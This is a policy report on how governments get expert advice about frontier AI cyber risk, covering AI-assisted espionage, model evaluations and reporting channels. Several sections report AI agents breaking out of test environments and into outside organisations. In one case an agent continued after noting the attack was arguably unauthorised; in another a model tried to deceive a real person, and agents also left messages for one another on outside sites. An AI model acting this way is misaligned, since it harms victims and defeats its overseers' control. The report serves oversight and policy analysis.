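# How governments obtain expert advice on frontier AI cyber risk

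## Why do governments need outside advice on AI and cyber attacks?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, can find flaws in software and break into weakly defended computer networks with little human help. Ministers and officials therefore have to judge what each new model can do, whom to warn about it, and sometimes whether to intervene in its release. Very few of them have trained an AI model or broken into a network. Most people with this experience work in a few AI companies, in security firms and universities, or in the more secretive parts of the state.

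Private companies have led the development of AI, which is unusual for a technology that bears on national security. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of Pentagon research, so the US government was already paying many of the people who understood them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, draws this comparison and calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands".

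Four events form the background to most of the recent advice:

- 13 November 2025: Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, discloses in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had Claude do most of the work of a spying operation.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities.
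- 12 June 2026: the US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gives its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, as the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that models under test had escaped and broken into another company, Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Meta discloses an incident of its own in August.

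### The basic terms

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, sets no threshold for model size or training compute, and treats the boundary as moving. Claude Mythos Preview was a frontier model in April 2026. Two years earlier, the frontier included models that could barely complete beginner-level hacking exercises, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

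A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that someone can use to break its security. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a memory error that Google's AI agent Big Sleep found in a widely used database engine. Such errors can let an attacker take control of a computer. An exploit is the code or method that uses a flaw to gain access or cause damage. Someone can know about a flaw without having an exploit for it. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a component that runs the code in web pages. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached the most severe outcome, running code of its own choice, on none of the 41, while the most capable closed models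 averaged 20.

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, meaning its maker publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Nobody can recall such a model, and its maker cannot monitor how people use it on their own machines.

Testers measure hacking skill with exercises such as capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove that the break-in worked. These tasks vary widely in difficulty. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in the professional-level PlaidCTF. Testers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where many-step attacks can run safely. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first exploring it to fully taking it over, which AISI estimates would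 take a human 20 hours.

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than without it. Egan and colleagues mention a case that Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a user with limited technical skill used an AI model to build malware that normally takes more expertise. A professional who could have written the same malware without the model would have gained much less from it. Researchers in different fields use the term "uplift" for different questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) drops it as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

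Containment means keeping a model under test from reaching systems outside its test environment. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face were running in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated.

### Who knows what

An AI company is the first to know its own model and can see how customers use it. Anthropic's staff detected the espionage campaign in September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, banned the accounts and notified the authorities. But Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used, and said the case probably reflected what was happening with other companies' models. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have had logs of how they used it.

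Security researchers know what it takes to turn clever code into a successful attack. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that testing a model's capabilities covers only part of the risk, because attackers may find a capability impractical in a real operation and some capabilities could do far more harm than others. Independent analysts brought this kind of knowledge to the espionage campaign. Woodward and Rogoyski report that these analysts noticed the hackers' tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that the novelty lay in the volume of activity and how the hackers coordinated it.

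Intelligence agencies know which states and criminal groups are active, what they are after, and what they could already do without AI. Much of this is secret, so it is hard to share with the people who build and test models. Companies cannot replace this knowledge themselves, and Egan and colleagues argue that they lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to do so. They cite the example of nuclear risk, where Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to have its models assessed.

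No group of experts has a full view of AI cyber risk, and the groups disagree about what kind of problem it is. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), which draws on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries, describes a split in method. Cyber security specialists tend to see AI as intensifying a familiar problem, and they reason from past incidents. AI safety researchers see it as a new kind of problem and reason about capabilities that no one has seen yet. Two competent advisers can therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether it marks an important change. Few people have both sets of skills, and AI companies pay them more than other employers do.

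Some governments have started to build this knowledge themselves. AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, and CAISI has assessed dozens of frontier models, some of them in classified settings. But *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists and found agreement that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Without its own benchmarks, according to a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the government must take capability claims "on faith rather than measurement". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The verdict seems a little harsh on CAISI, but it fits most other countries better. Models built by foreign companies threaten their infrastructure, and these countries depend on those companies' goodwill to learn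 how serious the threats are.

### What officials ask, and who can answer

Expert bodies tend to frame the problem broadly. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation for decision-makers, covers questions such as how AI might shift the balance between attack and defence and which metrics could track the change. Officials ask more direct questions, and each needs a different mix of people to answer it.

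Only people who have tested a model can say what it can do now, which means the developer's staff and whichever government testers have access. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the cyber range "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. But the model started with access to the network, the range had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI would not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. An official who wants to know that should also talk to people who defend networks.

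Testers alone cannot determine who could use the model for an attack. The developer knows who has access, security researchers can judge how much skill a user still needs, and intelligence agencies know which groups have the motive. In the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the hackers had to have its results checked by people who knew what a real result looked like. Almost anyone can get access to an open-weight model. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

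The pace of change is hard to measure because someone has to run comparable tests on successive models. Anthropic said in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every six months. AISI estimated in late 2025 that the length of cyber task models can complete unaided was doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months within three months. Individual test results go out of date just as quickly. On 30 March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, reported that no public model had completed its simulated attack on a company from end to end. Within weeks, Mythos Preview finished the "The Last Ones" range in AISI's tests. A newer version of the same model later finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second one that had defeated the earlier version. The National Academies concluded that there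 is still no widely accepted framework for measuring any of this, so a minister who hears a growth rate should ask what it measures.

AI expertise matters least in deciding what to defend first. The campaigns analysts have observed so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, weaknesses that the NCSC and incident responders have known about for years. AI specialists can help convey the urgency of repairs, since models may now find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

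Experts can help least with deciding whether to delay a model's release. Testers can describe the model, defenders can estimate how long repairs would take, and an intelligence agency may know whether an adversary already has something as capable. The National Academies judged that limits on access may give defenders some time but are unlikely to last, because capable models spread by other routes, including open-weight releases. Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how long. It was released about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. It was much further behind at writing exploits, so a delay would have given defenders more time against that capability. How much disruption to accept in exchange for those months is a political judgement, and neither Bengio and colleagues nor the National Academies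 recommend a policy.

### How the advice reaches a minister

Governments get advice through half a dozen channels. AI companies brief officials directly. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI run their own tests. Agencies with secret knowledge carry out classified reviews. For example, a US executive order of June 2026 set up a process in which the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, measures the cyber abilities of frontier models and shares the findings only as appropriate. Ministers appoint advisers, individually or to task forces and committees. Independent panels review the published evidence, as more than 100 experts did for the report by Bengio and colleagues. Where evidence is lacking, researchers can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' numerical judgements and combining them into an estimate.

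A minister needs a short answer by a particular day, while a researcher wants to run the test again and spell out what the result does not cover. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's problem the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Even a careful answer can quickly go out of date. In February 2026 they wrote that AI systems could not yet execute cyber attacks autonomously, but by mid-April AISI had watched a model take over a simulated network from start to finish. New research takes longer still. One American philanthropic funder told the Paris Peace Forum that getting from a call for proposals to paying out the money would likely take five months at best.

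Expert findings can also lose detail when governments pass them on quickly. Eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK's technology secretary and security minister wrote to business leaders. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told them that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before, and that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months. The letter left out AISI's caveat about undefended networks. It also didn't mention that AISI's published doubling time describes the length of tasks, which is much narrower than "capabilities". The ministers still gave firms the same practical advice as AISI, which was to get the basics of cyber security right. A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation and described the model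 as "incrementally more capable", whereas AISI's phrase had been "a step up".

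## What do AI companies tell governments, and when?

AISI was able to test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because Anthropic gave it early access. Much of what governments know about frontier AI comes from companies that choose to share it. Companies mostly report attackers misusing their models, new models with stronger hacking skills, and accidents in which their models got into other people's systems during testing. They have been slowest to report the accidents.

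### Misuse by attackers

Some officials knew about the espionage campaign weeks before Anthropic made it public in November 2025, because the company worked with "authorities" during its investigation. It did not name those authorities or their countries. In its full report, Anthropic said the campaign had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It had confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

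An official who read Anthropic's report in November had little to check it against. Anthropic named no victims and left out the network addresses and file signatures that security firms often publish so that defenders can search their logs for the same attacker. The affected organisations could confirm what had happened on their networks, and an intelligence agency could compare the account with what it knew about the attackers. But only Anthropic had the records that showed how much of the attack Claude had carried out.

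Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed and number of requests and on patterns of activity. It did not explain how it counted a unit of work, but two timed examples in its report allow a rough check. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The humans therefore accounted for between 1 and 14 per cent of the working time, which roughly fits the estimate. But they used those minutes to approve the attack and to choose which stolen data to take, and they had also picked the targets. People were still in charge of the attack, which a minister could miss on hearing only that it was "90 per cent AI".

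Outside analysts accepted most of this account. Woodward and Rogoyski call the campaign a qualitative change because attackers had until then mostly used AI as an assistant. They repeat the 80 to 90 per cent figure but cite only Anthropic's report and a law firm's memo about that report, so the figure still depends on Anthropic's reading of its own logs.

Anthropic and the outside analysts agreed that the hackers' tools were ordinary. Anthropic concluded from this that others could copy the approach quickly, while Woodward and Rogoyski stress that AI does not yet get attackers into well-maintained systems. Their point is probably more useful to a government, because organisations can learn from it what to fix.

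Anthropic has continued to publish these reports, and its September 2026 edition labels 37 groups or campaigns, compared with one in November 2025. Companies also warn each other. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a US House subcommittee, describes a private channel through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, the industry-funded non-profit that operates the channel. Many developers also have their own channels to the US government, including to CAISI, all of them voluntary.

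### New capabilities

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it also published a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix flaws more quickly. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* listed Google, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon among the companies with early access.

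Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, quickly summoned the heads of large American banks, including Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The Bank of England arranged a meeting the following week of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which the authorities and the financial industry plan for disruption. Duncan Mackinnon, the Bank's risk chief, was to chair the meeting, with the UK Treasury, the financial regulator and the NCSC attending.

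The people in these meetings had very different evidence. AISI could test the model on any task it chose, and the companies with early access could try it on their own software. Other officials had Anthropic's system card and whatever AISI passed on. City AM named the banks that Bessent called in but did not report what he showed them.

The system card reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. But once a model gets a perfect score, the test can't show how much more it could do. In June, Meserole warned Congress that many public cyber benchmarks were close to no longer giving useful information. A finance official who saw only the system card would have known that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, but not what it could do to a bank.

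British ministers got their summary from AISI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said publicly that AISI had found the model to be the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber" and that it had completed AISI's cyber range in full. He later clarified that the range simulated only a corporate network.

The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, later published a joint statement. In it, they referred firms to a webinar that the resilience group held on 14 May. They wrote that current frontier models can already do more than a skilled practitioner could, and do it faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They did not specify the models, the practitioner or the test. This claim was broader than AISI's, which was based on testing Mythos Preview on a network with no active defenders. The authorities told firms to make sure their boards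 understand the risk, to fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, to keep track of suppliers and open source software, and to be ready to recover from an attack. They added that none of this was a new requirement.

An unauthorized group also got around Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos by reaching the model through an outside vendor's systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident went beyond that vendor. The Reserve Bank of Australia began talking to regulators and government agencies about what it meant for the financial system.

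In testimony on 4 June, Meserole told members of Congress that the new models should not have surprised them. He cited an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the projection. But Mythos Preview's score was a gain of 13 points in a few months, after a gain of about 20 in the whole previous year. The tasks also measure software engineering, not hacking.

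His evidence on hacking shows the direction of progress more clearly than its speed. An AI system found a flaw in a common database in 2024, researchers used AI models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in spring 2025, and Google reported roughly 20 more that summer. Meanwhile, the UK authorities had called the latest models a "step-change in capability". Officials in London and members of Congress were therefore getting opposite descriptions of the same models at about the same time.

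### Accidents during testing

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring spotted the attack, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agent was its own. Several of its models had been taking a test of hacking skill, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and had broken into Hugging Face to find the test answers.

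In August, OpenAI published a longer account with dates, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The intrusion began around 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI therefore learned what its models had done about nine days after the intrusion began, when Hugging Face had already gone public.

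Accounts differ on who alerted whom. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Discovers More AI Agent Containment Breaches During Hacking Probe* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and contacted the FBI. OpenAI called this inaccurate without saying which part was wrong. The dates OpenAI gave do not settle the dispute, but they place its first alert three days after Hugging Face's public notice.

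The August account also revealed, as officials could not have learned in July, that an OpenAI team had seen agents getting on to the internet without permission in late May. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people in charge of the response did not understand how serious the earlier signs were, and testing resumed. OpenAI had fairly called its July notice preliminary, but anyone briefed from it would have thought the problem was about two weeks old, when it was closer to two months old.

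OpenAI did let outsiders check some of its work. The security firm CrowdStrike helped confirm what the models had done on both companies' networks. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated why the models behaved as they did and published their own report. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter later released by his office that these "hand-picked investigators" had only six days of supervised access and could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Those are real limits, but nobody outside Anthropic had comparable access for the 2025 espionage campaign.

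Woodward and Rogoyski object that the claim in much of the press that the models had gone rogue draws attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They also think regulators focus too much on the terms of model releases, when this failure happened before any release. They are right that an official should first ask who approved the test and who was watching it. Their claim that the models simply did what they were told is harder to accept after OpenAI's August account. One agent had noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, and the attack continued anyway.

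Other companies then found cases of their own. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. A week later it announced that its models had got into three other organisations' systems. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three had not noticed. If Anthropic had kept quiet, governments would probably not have heard about those two.

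Several of these accidents happened in tests run by the same contractor, a security startup called Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the problem in late July. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July and Meta disclosed one on 5 August. Google made its disclosure on 18 September, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the problem. Most of the dates below come from Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* and the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

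| Developer | Who was affected | When it happened | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16 July, Hugging Face; 21 July, OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July, Anthropic |
| Anthropic | A fourth outside system | January 2026 | September, Anthropic |
| Google | Three companies | May 2026 | 18 September, Google, after a press inquiry |
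| OpenAI | Australian health statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | Late September, Australia's prime minister |
| Not confirmed | Library and Archives Canada (attempts failed) | 28 May and 9 June 2026 | 28 September, the research lab Transluce |
| Anthropic | Philadelphia police website (a false tip) | 18 July 2026 | 9 October, Anthropic |

Anthropic's January case took the longest to come out. Its staff had used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but the search missed this one. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, they found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR to examine. This is a good argument for outside checks, since preparing for one uncovered the case.

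In the Australian case, the notification itself went wrong. An OpenAI model collecting data on medicine spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found this in August and notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. According to TechCentral.ie's *Australia condemns OpenAI after AI breach in health portal*, the company wrote to a generic email address that staff check once a day and often receives spam.

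Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public after speaking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Anews' *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government website* (2026) quoted Albanese's complaint about how OpenAI had notified the government, and his warning that the incident may have affected three other government systems. OpenAI had used a public mailbox, although it had better options, since Altman could speak to the prime minister directly. Albanese said investigators did not believe the model had reached any personal information. OpenAI said it was giving the affected organisations technical information to help them investigate.

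Independent researchers found some of the other cases first. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had visited US government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, and said it had found no sign of a compromise. The same day Transluce reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. Transluce itself told the Canadian government about them, and the government said there was no sign that anyone had got in. Reuters, relying on six independent investigators, found ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another, which was closer to spam than to hacking.

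AISI saw some of this behaviour in its own tests. According to an earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office, AISI revealed on 4 August that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had twice interacted with real outside accounts and services without permission. In another AISI test that summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person, and Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack. Anthropic published its findings on 23 October.

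The public cases are a small part of what the companies are looking into. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models behaved unexpectedly. Many of these may be harmless, but officials cannot tell how many because the companies decide which ones are serious enough to report. An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that the company was developing its own framework.

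### Testimony and letters

Company briefings mostly go to the executive branch. After OpenAI's July disclosure, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on it, according to a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Legislators have tended to hear later. Meserole testified eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. After the Hugging Face incident, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the subcommittee Meserole had testified to, had to ask OpenAI for a briefing. In their request, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published, they relied on public reporting and asked why nobody had noticed the activity sooner.

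Testimony has some advantages over a private briefing. Witnesses make their claims in public, legislators can question them, and anyone can check the sources. Meserole's footnotes cite the relevant pages of Anthropic's system card. He also gave Congress a short list of known attackers: groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that had used AI agents in their operations, and less skilled criminals who sold AI-written ransomware.

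But he was speaking for an organisation that AI companies fund. He said he would not advocate specific policies, and then advised policymakers to improve the existing voluntary channels instead of creating new ones. He also said companies hold back partly because they are unsure what antitrust and export control law lets them share with each other, and whether information they volunteer to an agency could become public. These are reasonable concerns, and Congress could address them without accepting the rest of his advice.

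Letters can produce more specific answers than hearings, though a company may decide how much to answer. Casar asked OpenAI about the incident, got a reply dated 31 August, and wrote again because he thought the company had released too little. On 4 August, State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law and asked it to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. They can enforce consumer protection and privacy law, so their request carries more weight than a congressman's letter. In Australia, OpenAI agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee on AI in October, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

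### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, less than a week after the Australian case became public, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

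1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

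The reports therefore go to the company's own directors. The signatories did not promise to tell any government, or the victim, when a model breaks into a system. OpenAI already had much of this structure in July, when its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face incident and outside firms were checking the findings. OpenAI still did not tell Australia until September, and then it used the public mailbox. A rule about whom to notify, and how soon, would have helped Australia more than another layer of internal checks.

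According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own. Days after OpenAI's July disclosure, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, had proposed a bill under which the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law one day, and they agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

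CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, reported that Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. It also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. At the time, a 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, protected companies that shared information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December.

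## How do government institutes test what a model can do?

The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI test frontier models, so officials in both countries do not have to rely entirely on companies' claims. The two governments announced the institutes around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both were called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

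### How the institutes get models

Companies provide their models voluntarily. By February 2024 AISI had begun testing systems before their release, and that April the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. By the end of the year they had published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to a copy of its annual review on Longterm Wiki. AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

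In return, AISI helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. The UK government (2025) described AISI's testing team as the biggest in any government-backed AI body.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI can, as a trusted partner, switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour in the public versions of their models. It does this to find the most a model can do, so its results describe a model that ordinary customers cannot buy. An official who wants to know what a criminal with a subscription could do also has to ask about the filters. AISI used to routinely give models open internet access in its cyber tests, but it now requires a specific reason, after agents in a July 2026 test used that access to target real people.

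Companies still decide which version AISI sees, and when. After AISI published its April results on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the same model, which did much better. AISI's access also depends on the American government. An American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its top models from all customers, including those in Britain, for almost three weeks.

### How a result reaches a minister

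AISI is part of the department that Liz Kendall runs, so its results can reach her without leaving the department. The Record reported that when she and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent their open letter to business leaders on 15 April 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published a companion post. He warned that AI would expose organisations that had neglected their security, but argued that its ability to find flaws could ultimately help defenders.

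AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, that it tracks progress to help governments prepare, then works with bodies such as the NCSC that advise businesses. On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned businesses that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence, and that the timeline "is not years, it is months".

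In the US, a CAISI test directly informed a government decision. After the export order, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards on Anthropic's models and judged them "extraordinarily strong", according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026). The order ended on 30 June, with conditions that covered detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. The Commerce Department had issued the order and also housed CAISI. This probably sped up the answer, but it left no separate body to check either the order or the test.

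### The evaluation of Mythos Preview

AISI's April 2026 evaluation had two parts. In the first, the model attempted capture-the-flag tasks. AISI sorts these into four levels of difficulty, which it defined most fully in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026):

- Technical non-expert: someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, can typically solve these.
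- Apprentice: roughly one to three years of security experience.
- Practitioner: three to ten years.
- Expert: ten years or more.

The definitions of these labels have changed slightly. AISI's December 2025 trends report had put the apprentice level at under one year of experience. For a minister who hears that models have gone "from apprentice to expert", the career comparison is therefore a rough guide.

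Each model gets several attempts at each task, and its score is the average success rate. AISI also limits how many tokens (chunks of text averaging somewhat less than a word) the model may process per attempt. In the April evaluation, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones, and gave the newest models five attempts per task. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks.

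A few weeks later, when AISI compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it put the same score at 68.6 per cent. The model had not got worse, and the score probably fell because it averages few tasks, in a suite that AISI keeps revising. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported 95 tasks in the suite at that point, and by July AISI counted 96. AISI also uses a 70-task subset for comparisons over time, and only eight of those are expert tasks. Even if the other 26 tasks were all expert ones, there would be 34 expert tasks, each worth about three percentage points. If there were only eight, each would be worth 12.5. Swapping or rerunning one or two tasks could easily move the score by four or five points.

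The second part of the evaluation was a 32-step cyber range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four sections. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three complete runs. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. So Mythos Preview either got through the hard middle of the attack or stalled there, as Opus 4.6 had.

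Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test didn't show whether the model could attack the machinery in, for example, a power station. AISI warned against reading the failure as reassurance.

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish "The Last Ones". AISI put its successes at 2 in 10 attempts in its first report and 3 in 10 in May. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently, so other developers' models would probably acquire it too.

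Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have established this alone, because neither could run the other's model with the filters off. AISI could put both models through the same tasks. The comparison mattered because sceptics were accusing Anthropic of exaggerating its model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the dispute.

### What ten attempts can show

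Ten attempts is a small sample. If the model's true success rate on "The Last Ones", the share of runs it would finish over thousands of attempts, were only 7 per cent, it would still finish three or more runs out of ten about once in every 40 sets of ten. If its true rate were 65 per cent, it would finish three or fewer about as rarely. Statisticians call the range from 7 to 65 per cent a 95 per cent confidence interval for a result of three out of ten. The table gives the interval for each result on "The Last Ones".

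| Model | Full runs in ten attempts | True success rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1 | under 1 to 45 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 (first report) | 2 | 3 to 56 per cent |
| Mythos Preview (April version) | 3 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 | 26 to 88 per cent |

The intervals overlap heavily. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as three successes versus six could turn up by luck about a quarter of the time. Whether GPT-5.5 finished two runs or three makes no practical difference.

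There is better evidence that the newer version improved. It finished "Cooling Tower", which the April version never did. The average number of steps is also more informative than the number of full runs, because every attempt adds to it, including failed ones. For an official, the safest reading of the April result is that the model can sometimes complete the whole attack, which no earlier model had done, but the data are too limited to put its success rate at three in ten.

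### What the tests leave out

AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The NCSC had written in March that current models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so the range left out what was most likely to stop them. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access. AISI said it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response.

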